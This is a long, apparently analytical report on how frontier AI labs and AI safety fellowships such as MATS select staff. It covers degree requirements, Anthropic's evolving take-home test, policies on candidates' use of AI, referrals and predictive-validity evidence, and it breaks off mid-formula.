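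Anthropic does more of its selection through the application form. For one alignment role, it asked applicants for a link to their most relevant work, three projects they would like to do there, and an example of something meaningful they had done in line with their values. It advises applicants to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source code at the top of their résumés. In technical interviews, candidates write code live and may look things up.

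A degree matters most when someone reads the CV and much less at the skills assessment, where the interviewer can see the candidate's code. It can matter again when the lab asks for references, because a PhD supervisor has watched the candidate do research for years. A self-taught applicant has to find someone else who can describe their work in the same detail.

Every Anthropic candidate also has a culture interview, according to Mills's *Scoop* (2026) on the news site Axios. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Others remembered a milder question about safety and revenue, perhaps because interviewers get suggested questions rather than a fixed script. Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced. The interviewer can come from any department and can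 reject someone who passed every technical round, according to *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026), a second-hand account on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

A degree doesn't directly help candidates with such questions, but paid coaching might. Mills noted that some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching or mock interviews. The founder of one coaching company reasoned that this is cheap if it raises a salary by $200,000. Coaching costs everyone about the same, so it is a poor signal by Spence's standard, and an interview that rewards it partly selects for people who can afford it.

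### What the adverts ask for

Two Anthropic adverts show how hard it can be to find the actual degree requirement. For *Research Engineer, Pre-training*, a job on the team that develops its next language models, Anthropic lists a master's or PhD in computer science, machine learning or a related field among the qualifications. Further down, under "Logistics", it requires only a bachelor's degree in a related field "or equivalent experience". For *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, Anthropic tells candidates that they need no formal certifications or education credentials, then repeats the bachelor's requirement.

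The sentence about a bachelor's degree is identical in both adverts, so Anthropic probably adds it to all of them, while each team writes its own list of qualifications. If so, the pre-training team wanted graduate study and the alignment team didn't. Even the master's or PhD was probably a strong preference rather than a requirement, because Anthropic encouraged people to apply even if they didn't meet every qualification. The alignment job, whose list included no degree, also had the higher top salary, at $690,000 against $425,000.

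"Or equivalent experience" is a degree equivalency, a rule that lets experience or training substitute for a degree. Neither advert specifies how much experience is enough. Someone at the company has to decide for each applicant, so two people with the same background could get different answers.

OpenAI's interview guide describes the people it wants without mentioning a degree. The company looks for experts and for people with "high potential", meaning they have learned a new field quickly and produced results in it. Expertise and potential are both harder to check on a CV than a degree is.

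### Scientists and engineers at Google DeepMind

DeepMind used to have the strongest reputation for caring about credentials. In older forum discussions, several people who knew the labs wrote that it hired only PhDs as research scientists and gave research engineers less freedom than other labs did. A DeepMind safety researcher agreed that the PhD requirement was basically true in practice, although the written requirement allowed exceptions. Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Alignment*, an undated advert from that period, requires at least a "PhD in a technical field or equivalent practical experience". It describes the lab's research scientists as people who had already done pioneering work as doctoral students, postdocs or professors.

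The safety researcher disputed the second point and could name two engineers who were leading safety projects. The researcher thought scientists led more projects because people with PhDs are usually better at leading research, and that a lab that ignored job titles would have much the same leaders. Others replied that DeepMind had separate career ladders for the two jobs, with different expectations, while OpenAI didn't formally distinguish them. One of them knew DeepMind engineers who had found it difficult to lead projects because of their title.

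Counting who leads projects can't show whether scientists or engineers lead them better. If engineers rarely get to lead, few of them will have a record of leading, and managers will go on believing that scientists are better at it. Spence's employer has the same problem, because it never hires the people it doubts and so never learns whether they would have done well.

The distinction has since become much weaker. By early 2025 the safety team was telling applicants that engineers didn't need a PhD, and neither did scientists with comparable research skill. In 2026 Farquhar and Shah described a single role, "member of technical staff", in which some people lean towards engineering and others towards science. In Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), successful applicants could become either research scientists or software engineers, depending on their background.

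Google's minimum requirements for scientists now depend largely on seniority. Google's *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026), for a job controlling AI agents that might act against their developers' wishes, does not require a PhD. Google's *Research Scientist, Agent Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026), for a job training AI agents, lists a PhD as preferred but not required. Google's *Senior Research Scientist, Frontier AI, DeepMind* (2026) and a safety advert from DeepMind (2026), both for senior posts, still require a PhD or equivalent.

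| Role, June–July 2026 | Minimum education (or equivalent practical experience) | Other minimum requirements include |
|---|---|---|
| Research engineer, AGI safety | Bachelor's | 3 years in software or machine learning; work with research teams |
| Research scientist, loss of control | Bachelor's | 2 years in engineering; work in a frontier AI research and development environment |
| Research scientist, agent post-training | Bachelor's or master's | 2 years training models or building agents |
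| Senior research scientist, frontier AI | PhD | 2 years leading a research agenda |
| Senior staff research scientist, Gemini safety | PhD | 6 years in machine learning; at least one publication |

Some of this change may only be in how the adverts are written. According to its careers page, *Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity*, Google DeepMind is moving its open roles to Google's main jobs site, and the newer adverts follow Google's format of minimum and preferred qualifications. But the forum testimony, the 2025 advice and the 2026 adverts all suggest the same change, so DeepMind's hiring has probably changed too.

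A lower degree requirement doesn't always make a job easier to get. Google's loss-of-control role requires experience in a frontier AI research and development environment instead of a higher degree. Applicants can get that experience at very few employers, mostly Google and its competitors. A new PhD graduate who had never worked at a lab could fail this requirement, while a lab engineer with a bachelor's degree would meet it.

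### Anthropic's take-home test

The best-documented work test at a frontier lab is Anthropic's take-home test for performance engineers, who make programs run faster on the specialised chips used for AI. Tristan Hume, who designed it, tells its history in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026). In November 2023 Anthropic was buying far more computing power than before and had too few performance engineers. Hume asked on Twitter for people to email the company, and more promising candidates replied than it could interview, so he spent two weeks building the test to sort them.

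The test used a Python simulation of a chip resembling Google's TPUs, which are designed for machine learning. The chip had several cores, could apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and could run several instructions in the same clock cycle, the basic unit of a chip's time. Programmers had to manage its fast memory by hand. Candidates received a program that followed paths through a branching data structure one step at a time. They had four hours to rewrite it to do as much as possible in parallel, and the fewer clock cycles it took, the better the result. The original version also had a bug that they had to fix first.

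Hume chose a task that didn't involve deep learning, because most performance engineers had never worked on it and could learn it on the job. He also made the problem too large for even strong candidates to finish, so scores would spread out. Candidates could use AI tools, an exception to Anthropic's usual rule for take-homes.

One candidate in the first batch scored far above the rest. He started in February 2024 and soon found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Hume called the test predictive because of this hire, but one success is weak evidence. Later research on how well such tests predict performance is a better guide. The test did let Anthropic consider many more people. More than 1,000 candidates have completed it since early 2024, and dozens of them, probably a few percent, now work there.

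Several of the team's best engineers came directly from undergraduate study with little experience on paper, but their test scores gave Anthropic the confidence to hire them. The test could therefore make up for a lack of work experience or a PhD. Hume gives no example of someone with no degree.

Hume estimated that by May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better by giving the whole task to Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all candidates within the four-hour limit.

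Hume first fixed the test by finding the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and starting there. The second version had cleaner starting code and new chip features, but it used only one core because Claude could already split work across several. He also cut the test from four hours to two, mainly because the longer test was hard to schedule and had delayed hiring by weeks. The new version depended more on clever ideas and less on debugging or writing a lot of code.

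The test worked for several months, until Hume tried it on an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. The model reached the passing score in under an hour and then stopped, as most people do, at what looked like a hard limit on memory speed. When Hume told it what score was possible, it found the trick for getting around the limit. After two hours, it had matched the best human score for that time, set by a candidate who had relied heavily on Claude 4.

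Hume later published the original problem as an open challenge, using the second version's chip so that scores would be comparable:

| Solver | Clock cycles |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, many hours | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, casual session; roughly the best human in 2 hours | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 2 hours in a system built for long attempts | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours in that system | 1,487 |
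| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours in an improved system | 1,363 |

With unlimited time, the fastest human solution was still well ahead of all of these in January 2026. But a human advantage that takes days to appear is useless for a two-hour test.

Colleagues suggested banning AI, but Hume thought a ban would be hard to enforce and wanted candidates to work as they would on the job. Others proposed requiring candidates to beat Claude's score by a wide margin. Hume worried that, because people spend about half of a two-hour test reading the problem, their best strategy might be to sit back and watch Claude.

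Hume tried a harder problem from his own work, rearranging data on a chip without causing conflicts in its memory. Claude found a shortcut that he hadn't thought of. He changed the problem to block it, and Claude solved that version too when given more time to reason. In hindsight Hume thought the problem was a poor choice because engineers had struggled with it on many kinds of chip, which gave Claude plenty of examples to learn from.

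Hume drew on Zachtronics games for the third version of the test. These are programming puzzle games with strange and very limited instruction sets. Candidates now solve several unrelated puzzles in as few instructions as possible and must build their own debugging tools. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle he tried on it, and his colleagues could still beat the model. Early scores matched the quality of candidates' past work, and one of Hume's most capable colleagues did better than any candidate.

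Hume regretted losing the realism of the original test. "The replacement works because it simulates novel work", he wrote. The new test is less of a work sample and probably closer to a general test of problem-solving. That may suit a bright newcomer better than an experienced engineer, whose knowledge of real chips now helps less. Hume also wondered how long the new test would last, and Anthropic has since released stronger models, including Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

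### Rules on candidates' use of AI

Elicit, which makes AI research tools, has had similar trouble. Its *Engineering interviews in the era of agents* describes how Opus 4.5 solved the company's new take-home test almost at the first attempt. Some candidates have also used AI to answer Elicit's screening questions in real time.

Anthropic's rules on applicants' use of AI have changed several times and differ by stage. The alignment advert told people not to use AI assistants in the application, because Anthropic wanted to see their motivation and writing without help. The company relaxed its rules in July 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* asks applicants to write their own first drafts, then lets them use Claude to improve the wording and to prepare for interviews. They can't use it in live interviews or take-homes unless Anthropic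 explicitly permits it, as it does for Hume's test.

DeepMind's safety team wants applicants to write to it in their own words but allows unlimited use of coding agents in every engineering interview. Farquhar and Shah expect most people who don't use the agents to fail, because the team mostly cares how productive someone will be with strong agents. Google is testing a milder version of this policy for some junior and mid-level software jobs in the US (Shibu, 2026, *Google Is Testing a New Rule That Could Transform Job Interviews*). Candidates can use an AI assistant, and interviewers grade their "AI fluency", including how well they write prompts and debug the output.

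DeepMind's rule makes sense if engineers now mostly direct agents, since a test without agents would measure a skill the job hardly uses. The case for Anthropic's rule is that code written by a model shows little about how a candidate thinks. Hume's experience supports both sides. He kept AI in the test because engineers use it at work, but had to redesign the test twice because the model was doing too much of it. Allowing AI probably works best when an interviewer can watch how a candidate directs the agent and checks its output, which a take-home score doesn't show.

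In October 2026 Felix Rieseberg, an engineering manager at Anthropic, dropped his team's coding interview because he no longer learned anything useful from it (TechSpot, *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them*, 2026). He now looks in résumés and portfolios for small prototypes that show taste and principled thinking, though he hasn't settled on a lasting replacement. Other Anthropic teams probably still use the coding interview. TechSpot also cited an October survey of 1,500 employers, in which 62.5 percent of those in the information sector required skills tests at the application stage. About 70 percent had moved their tests to supervised or in-person sessions.

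### Who gets to take the test

"Degree-blind" hiring could mean that nobody sees the degree, that nobody requires one, or that having one doesn't affect the result. The labs mostly claim that they don't require a degree, and none of them describes hiding education from the person who reads the CV.

This matters most for self-taught engineers. One answer in the forum discussion listed Redwood Research, Anthropic and OpenAI's safety team as employers that had hired them. The DeepMind researcher thought DeepMind would also hire them as engineers, since its interviews tested skill, but it had too many applicants to interview everyone. DeepMind would interview anyone the researcher personally recommended, and after that their skills would mostly decide the outcome. Public work could also lead to an interview. When the researcher was choosing interns at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a blog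 post by an engineer named Matthew Rahtz was easily good enough for one.

Frontier labs have hired people without any degree, but not often. One person with no undergraduate degree taught themselves machine learning, published papers without much mentoring and then joined OpenAI, but warned others not to generalise from their unusual case. Another commenter thought that OpenAI and Anthropic often hired people without PhDs but rarely people without an undergraduate degree.

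Referrals can greatly affect who gets hired even if every interview is fair. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, 50 of them with referrals, and the lab can interview 100. It interviews all 50 referred applicants and picks 50 more at random from the other 950. Interviewers don't know who was referred and pass one candidate in five. Ten of the 50 referred applicants get offers, or 20 percent, compared with ten of the other 950, or about 1 percent.

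Now suppose that half of the 1,000 went to elite universities and that 40 of the 50 referrals go to them, because employees tend to know people like themselves. Applicants from elite universities then have about a 2.6 percent chance of an offer overall, against 1.4 percent for everyone else, even though nobody looked at a degree. These numbers are invented, but any lab that interviews referred candidates first and recruits heavily from a few universities will see a similar effect.

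Referrals are still useful because a colleague who has worked with someone for six months has seen far more than a two-hour test can show, including whether they finish things and admit mistakes. For safety work, employers may also want evidence that a person can be trusted with dangerous models. The sensible criticism of referrals is that people outside the field's usual cities, universities and programmes have few chances to earn one.

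Bloomberg's *Google’s AI team tells job seekers its HR filters are unreliable* (2026) reports that the DeepMind safety team offered candidates a way around its own company's screening. Candidates could fill in a special form to make sure that someone on the team saw their application. The team warned in a document that the normal system might wrongly reject a CV or take too long to pass it on. It asked readers not to share the document widely, so people with contacts in the field were more likely to hear of the form. Google denied that its systems filter people out incorrectly and said the form offered "no shortcuts to getting hired", though it could still be a shortcut to having someone on the team read the application.

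Hume's original test needed no such form. People found it through a public post, and a program could measure their solutions, so Anthropic could consider people it knew nothing about. A lab that replaces such a test with live interviews or careful reading of portfolios has to spend staff time on each candidate, so it can assess fewer people and will probably choose them by CV and referral.

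## Fellowships as a substitute credential

Someone who knows nobody at a lab can still earn a referral by joining a fellowship, a research programme lasting a few months under an experienced mentor. Fellowships don't award degrees, but AI safety employers recruit from them much as other employers recruit from good universities.

### What a fellowship certifies

When someone has finished a fellowship, an employer knows that the programme picked them from a large pool, can ask a mentor who watched them work for months how they did, and can usually read a paper from the fellowship.

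In Spence's model, workers sort themselves by ability because schooling is easier for abler workers. Fellowships pay their participants, so nearly any applicant would gain from a place, and weaker candidates have little reason not to apply. A place is therefore only as informative as the judgement of the people who assess applications.

The months of observed work in a fellowship are probably worth more. The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 trusted a colleague's endorsement more than publications, but thought little of ordinary academic recommendations because "every professor says their students are brilliant". An AI safety researcher who has mentored ten people can say how the eleventh compares, and an employer who has hired some of those ten knows how much to trust the mentor's judgment.

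Some fellows go on to work for the organization that mentored them. Aryan Bhatt worked under Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research during the Astra Fellowship, later joined Redwood and now runs a team there. Michael Chen worked with METR during Astra and joined its policy team right afterwards. Both examples come from a recruitment page, Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, so they show how this route works but not how often fellows are hired this way.

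Employers also told MATS that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Fellows rarely come up with a project entirely on their own. At Anthropic, mentors pitch projects, and fellows choose one and help shape it. A good paper from such a project is strong evidence that its author can run experiments, but weaker evidence that they can find a question worth asking, which is most of a research lead's job.

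LASR Labs, a programme in London, tries to teach some of that judgement by having participants spend their first week comparing possible projects. But teams of three or four write its papers, so an employer needs the supervisor to explain who did what.

Some of the employers told MATS they wanted to assess people for longer and in more realistic conditions. Others proposed four-week work trials, which would let them see four or five times as many candidates but produce less research. The employers also liked the idea of a standard evaluation, in which each mentor would rate a fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence, giving the fellowship something like a degree transcript.

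### Five programmes compared

MATS, a non-profit, takes about 120 fellows at a time. Anthropic runs a fellowship for people outside the company, and OpenAI (2026) announced its own pilot, which began in September. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs the Astra fellowship. *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* describes the machine-learning half of that programme. The terms below come from the programmes' own announcements and adverts.

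| Programme | Length | Pay | Entry rules | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks, with a possible 6–12 months more | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals | No degree required; technical applicants need no machine-learning experience | Tests, two references, mentors' review |
| Anthropic Fellows, 2026 | 4 months, with possible extension | $3,850 a week in the US | No PhD, machine-learning experience or papers needed | Reference check, technical tests, interviews |
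| OpenAI Safety Fellowship, 2026–27 | Just under 5 months | Monthly stipend | Research ability ahead of specific credentials | References required |
| Constellation's Astra, 2026–27 | 5 months | $8,400 a month | No AI safety experience needed | Coding test, work tests, interview, at least two references |
| LASR Labs, winter 2027 | 13 weeks | £15,000 in total, plus food and flights | No specific experience needed | Skills test and interview |

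Anthropic pays the most, about $65,000 over four months at its US rate. MATS pays $19,200 for twelve weeks and also provides free housing.

None of the five lists a degree as a requirement. Anthropic includes its usual staff rule, a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, in the fellows advert but states that it doesn't apply to fellows. A fellow without a degree could later offer four months of Anthropic-supervised research as the "equivalent experience" for a staff job, although Anthropic doesn't promise to count it.

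In practice, fellowships mostly substitute for a PhD. Nearly all MATS applicants have been to college, and Anthropic describes its successful fellows as coming from physics, mathematics, computer science and other quantitative subjects. People who never went to university can apply, but almost all of their competitors will have gone.

Anthropic's fellows mainly use open-source models and public interfaces, and OpenAI's get no access to internal systems, so each lab learns how a fellow does research but less about how they would cope with its own code. Employers told MATS that one skill new people lacked was finding their way around a large production codebase.

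### The MATS funnel

MATS has published an unusually detailed account of how it chose its summer 2026 cohort, the first for which it reviewed applications centrally. Previously, each research stream (one or more mentors with a shared agenda) reviewed its own applicants.

Applicants first described their background and motivation. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short, about one in ten, and then graded the others' materials against written criteria. On the empirical track, which three quarters of applicants chose, research skills made up 50 percent of the score, technical execution 35 percent and soft skills 15 percent. The technical execution score was 50 percent machine-learning engineering, 30 percent software engineering and 20 percent mathematics.

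The subject of an applicant's research mattered too. MATS counted research skills in full if the person's experience matched the streams they wanted, at 85 percent if it was in a neighbouring area and at 60 percent if it was distant. If two applicants had identical marks, but one had a doctorate on language models and the other on the chemistry of glaciers, the chemist would get 80 percent of the other's score, because research skills made up half the total (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.35 + 0.15). A doctorate could therefore help through the research in it, but much less if the subject was distant. Anthropic's early hiring was different, as most of its PhDs were physicists.

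Roughly the top 600 on the empirical track went on to the last stage, where applicants chose particular streams and the mentors listed the people they wanted in order of preference. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives exact figures for all tracks together:

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | 100% |
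| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached the last stage | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Drew interest from at least one stream | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

Of the 804 applicants who reached the mentors, 638 had chosen the empirical track. The machine-graded stage rejected 1,187 people and the mentors rejected 615, but the mentors rejected a larger share of the applicants they considered, ranking fewer than one in four. The 63 people they ranked but MATS couldn't place went on a waiting list.

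Applicants could also advance by routes other than the machine score. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, 14 applicants advanced by a special route because of a coding test. Streams ranked five of them but none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced in the ordinary way. Fourteen of Neel Nanda's trainees failed the machine-graded stage, but eight of them still ended up on a ranked list, mostly through the selection process he runs alongside MATS's. These groups are tiny, but they suggest that the score missed some people whom mentors wanted. They don't show whether the people mentors want go on to do the best research.

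MATS has since added tests. Applicants for winter 2027 took a 20-minute reasoning test at the start, and those who advanced on the empirical track took one or two assessments of research taste and technical skill. MATS then made offers through a matching process that used both applicants' and mentors' preferences.

### What a referee from the field is worth

Applicants for summer 2026 could each name up to two referees, and an AI tool sorted the referees by where they worked. In MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, streams ranked 19.6 percent of the 250 applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2 percent of everyone else. The rates for all other kinds of referee were well below 19.6 percent, including 11.3 percent for applicants with a referee in academic AI or machine learning and 4.4 percent for those with one from an industry unrelated to AI.

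The figures can't show that finding an AI safety referee nearly triples an applicant's chances, partly because "everyone else" includes people who gave no referee. MATS collected references at the second stage, so many applicants who didn't reach it never supplied any. The analysis found no reference for 412 people, and streams ranked only three of them. Excluding all 412 raises the rate for everyone else from 7.2 to 8.9 percent.

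The bigger problem is that people with an AI safety referee differ from other applicants in ways that matter to mentors. They have usually worked or studied with someone in the field, and done well enough to ask for a recommendation. This difference alone could produce MATS's figures, as an invented example shows. Suppose mentors never look at references, and rank 25 percent of strong applicants and 5 percent of weaker ones. If 73 percent of the people with an AI safety referee are strong, against 11 percent of the others, then mentors will rank 19.6 percent of the first group and 7.2 percent of the second, the same as in MATS's data.

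Mentors could read the references, so a familiar name probably helped some applicants. MATS could measure how much by hiding the referees' employers from a random half of its reviewers and comparing the rankings.

MATS also ran an analysis of only the empirical-track applicants who had reached the last stage. It measured how well different features predicted who would be ranked using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant scores higher than a randomly chosen unranked one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Having an AI safety referee gave 0.57, which means that such referees were about 14 percentage points more common among the ranked applicants than among the others. All the information about references together gave 0.63, compared with 0.68 for the machine-graded score. In earlier cohorts, references mostly repeated what other features already showed about how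 mentors later rated a fellow.

MATS nevertheless recommended making it more obvious to reviewers which applicants have an AI safety referee, as the easiest way to tell that "this person [is] in the field". If MATS does this, having one will matter more in future rounds, however much it mattered in this one.

### What alumni go on to do

In the 2024 MATS alumni survey, 78 percent of the 72 respondents said they were working on alignment: 49 percent had a job or internship in the field and 29 percent were doing research independently. Sixty-eight percent had published alignment research during or since the programme, most often as a LessWrong post. Just over half had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64 percent accepted an offer.

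Fewer than half of the roughly 157 alumni surveyed answered, and about 56 said they worked on alignment. The true share was between 36 percent, if none of those who didn't answer worked on alignment, and 90 percent, if all of them did. The 78 percent among respondents is probably too high, because people who have left the field have less reason to fill in its survey.

Other programmes report similar figures. MATS now says that 75 percent of its alumni from before 2026 work in the field. LASR Labs reports 90 percent for its earlier cohorts, and Constellation reports over 80 percent for Astra's first cohort. *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, the closest thing to an outside check, collected LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships and found about 80 percent still in AI safety. It describes this figure as a rough indication, produced quickly with help from AI tools and some subjective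 judgement.

All these programmes choose people who already want to work on AI safety, and many would have found a way in anyway. In the 2024 survey, 78 percent said their publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without MATS, but these answers are guesses. MATS could get better evidence by comparing, in a few years, the careers of the 126 people who got a place in summer 2026 with those of the 63 on the waiting list, who were nearly as attractive to mentors. This would be similar to the study of workers who barely passed or failed their diploma exam.

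A 2025 MATS survey of 123 alumni asked how the programme had helped them. The most common answer was increased skill (32 people), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The last three, which all concern being noticed or vouched for, add up to 75 mentions. Taking part was again voluntary, so these answers probably overstate the programme's benefits too.

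Anthropic has the firmest evidence, because it knows whom it hired. More than 200 people have taken part in its programme since early 2025, and over 35 percent of fellows from past cohorts went on to join the company full-time. If that share holds for all 200, about 70 fellows became staff. Anthropic similarly wrote in its July advert that 25 to 50 percent of fellows in earlier cohorts got a full-time offer. Fellows seem several times more likely to get a job than people who took Hume's performance-engineering test, but Anthropic had already selected the fellows and then watched them for four months. It hasn't said how many of those it hired lacked a PhD, or a degree of any kind.

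### The ladder objection

Fellowships are supposed to open AI safety to people without the usual credentials. Critics object that fellowships have themselves become a usual credential, and that applicants now need other credentials to get in.

MATS accepts 4 to 7 percent of applicants, about the same rate as the most famous American universities, and has had only 631 alumni in total. In an older, undated comment, Ryan Kidd of MATS put the rate at about 15 percent and said that many of the people MATS turned away were very proficient researchers or engineers.

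MATS's advice to applicants also resembles a ladder. MATS suggests that they first join another research programme such as SPAR or PIBBSS, take a bootcamp such as ARENA, or complete a master's or PhD in AI safety with a strong supervisor. The last suggestion may not help someone who wants a fellowship in place of a PhD.

Constellation encourages Astra applicants to include a referee from its network where possible. It also handles applications for the Anthropic fellowship and provides workspace for OpenAI's fellows, so three of the five programmes run partly through one organisation in Berkeley. A newcomer in a city with no AI safety group can't easily meet anyone in Constellation's network before applying.

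Shared opinions help as well. MATS asked applicants to rank the risks from AI and scored how closely their order matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 15.1 percent of the people in the top fifth on this score and 3.8 percent of those in the bottom fifth. MATS has a fair reason to ask, since it wants fellows who care about the dangers it was set up to reduce. But someone who has thought hard about AI and reached an unusual view will score lower than someone who has read the same forums as the staff.

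Returning applicants to fellowships do better than new ones, which favours people who can afford to keep applying. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that streams ranked 15.2 percent of returning applicants and 6.2 percent of new ones. Returners were a quarter of the applicants but nearly half of those ranked. MATS thinks most of the gap comes from the earlier stages, because it narrows among empirical-track applicants who reach the mentors. It doesn't narrow much, though, as mentors still ranked 25.9 percent of returners in that group and 14.6 percent of first-timers. Some returners had improved in the meantime, some had come close before, and some had learned how to fill in the form. In a discussion of *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers*, one person described applying to many fellowships over six months without success.

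The best reply to all this is that most fellows didn't do a series of fellowships. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* found that only 12.4 percent had done another AI safety fellowship first (15.1 percent at MATS), and 21.5 percent had done more than one, counting fellowships before and after. The author had expected more and concluded that fellowships mostly take people from outside the usual pipeline. One commenter compared people who do several to students trying out different internships.

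In MATS's own data, the number of kinds of AI safety activity an applicant had taken part in, such as courses and research programmes, barely predicted whether a stream would rank them (an AUC of 0.525), so collecting courses doesn't seem to help much. LASR Labs has taken current undergraduates, engineers with ten years at Google, and PhDs in chemistry and physics who had never done AI safety research.

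Fellowships also require a much smaller commitment than degrees. A PhD takes years, while a fellowship takes a few months and pays a stipend, and a rejected applicant loses mainly the time spent on the application. MATS doesn't hold earlier rejections against applicants and says it often accepts people who have applied several times.

Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different stages. The fellowship data undercount earlier steps, since they cover perhaps a third to a half of alumni and people are less likely to list junior programmes on LinkedIn. Even so, few fellows seem to have needed a string of courses. The most successful applicants were unusually likely to have a referee who already worked in AI safety. Having such a referee may only be a sign of ability, as the invented example showed, but newcomers find one harder to get than a certificate from an online course.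 So fellowships are easier to enter than a PhD for people who already know someone in the field, but that advantage is probably much smaller for people who don't.

MATS could test this by checking which earlier programmes its ranked applicants had attended. It can't do so reliably for summer 2026, because a fault in the application form swapped the boxes for courses and research programmes.

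## How well these signals predict research performance

Mentors' rankings of applicants show whom they want to work with, but not whether those people will do good research. Most evidence on AI safety hiring only covers selection up to the offer. Judging a signal requires comparing what selectors saw beforehand with what people did afterwards. Psychologists have done this for ordinary jobs for about a century, MATS has done it for its fellows, and several universities have done it for their doctoral students.

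### Predictive validity

Predictive validity is the correlation between a score at selection and later performance. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Hiring correlations look small but can still be useful. If a test has a validity of 0.3, someone who scores in the top half has about a 60 percent chance of performing in the top half, compared with 50 percent by chance. At 0.5 the chance is 67 percent. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that the test accounts for, so a validity of 0.3 accounts for 9 percent.

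When the outcome is a yes or a no, such as an offer, AUC does a similar job, with 0.5 meaning chance.

### Estimates for ordinary jobs

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) combined 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing employees. Most of the studies measured performance by supervisors' ratings. Work-sample tests predicted performance best, while years of education predicted it little better than handwriting analysis, which had a validity of 0.02.

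Many of these estimates were probably too high because of how researchers corrected for range restriction. An employer can only observe the performance of people it hired. If it hired them for their high test scores, their scores are all fairly similar, and the correlation between score and performance shrinks. To correct for this, researchers use a formula to estimate the correlation among all applicants.

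Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain the error in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. About 80 percent of the studies tested existing employees who had been hired on other evidence, so the range of their scores was barely restricted. Earlier reviews had still applied the large correction that suits studies of applicants. The table compares the 1998 estimates with those Sackett and colleagues first published in 2022.

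| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work-sample tests | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Reference checks | 0.26 | none |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Years of education | 0.10 | none |

The estimate for work samples fell for a different reason. Schmidt and Hunter had no data to correct their figure for range restriction, so it must have dropped mainly because of newer studies. The estimate for mental ability has since fallen again, to 0.23, in a review of studies from this century.

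Some psychologists still defend larger corrections, arguing that range restriction can matter among existing employees too. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can, but only where the test correlates above 0.7 with the employer's hiring method and the employer hired one applicant in ten or fewer. They think few of the old studies meet both conditions.

Even with the lower numbers, the methods closest to the job predict performance better than general measures of ability or personality. That supports the labs' practice of setting realistic tasks, although work samples only suit people who already know the work. Validity also varies a lot between settings. For structured interviews, where everyone gets the same questions and the answers are scored, it ranged from about 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80 percent of settings. Work samples varied less, with a low end of 0.21.

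The 0.10 correlation between education and job performance is based on years of schooling, so it treats a doctorate in machine learning like one in medieval history. It also comes from comparing people who applied for the same job, who tend to have similar schooling. Schmidt and Hunter put the correlation between education and mental ability at about 0.55 in the general population, but assumed it was zero within a pool of applicants. Education predicted how much people learned in job training better, with a correlation of 0.20. The 0.10 figure is a good reason not to prefer an applicant for having two more years at university, but it doesn't measure what a relevant PhD is worth in a research job. Nobody seems to have estimated that for AI safety.

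### MATS's coding test

The closest thing to such evidence is an analysis of MATS's own selection, dated 10 May 2026. It lists no author and is not on MATS's website, but it uses internal applications and mentors' private ratings, so someone working with MATS almost certainly produced it. Some of its summaries contradict its tables, and the tables are more reliable.

For three cohorts, applicants took the same automated coding test, run by the company CodeSignal. At the end of the programme, mentors rated each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the mission. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the test with both the admission decision and the average rating:

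| Cohort | Applicants tested | Passed the bar | AUC for passing | Fellows rated | Correlation with rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 499 | 60 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8 | 894 | 72 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9 | 924 | 117 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

People with high scores were clearly more likely to get into MATS, but none of the three correlations between scores and performance in the program differs reliably from zero. The analysis concluded that MATS should drop the test or give it less weight.

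The obvious objection is range restriction, and a worked example shows how strong the effect can be. Take a test that correlates 0.4 with performance among all applicants, and an employer who hires the top 5 percent of scorers and looks at nothing else. The scores of the people hired spread only 0.37 times as widely as those of all applicants. The formula for the correlation among them, with *r* for the original correlation and *u* for the ratio of the spreads, is

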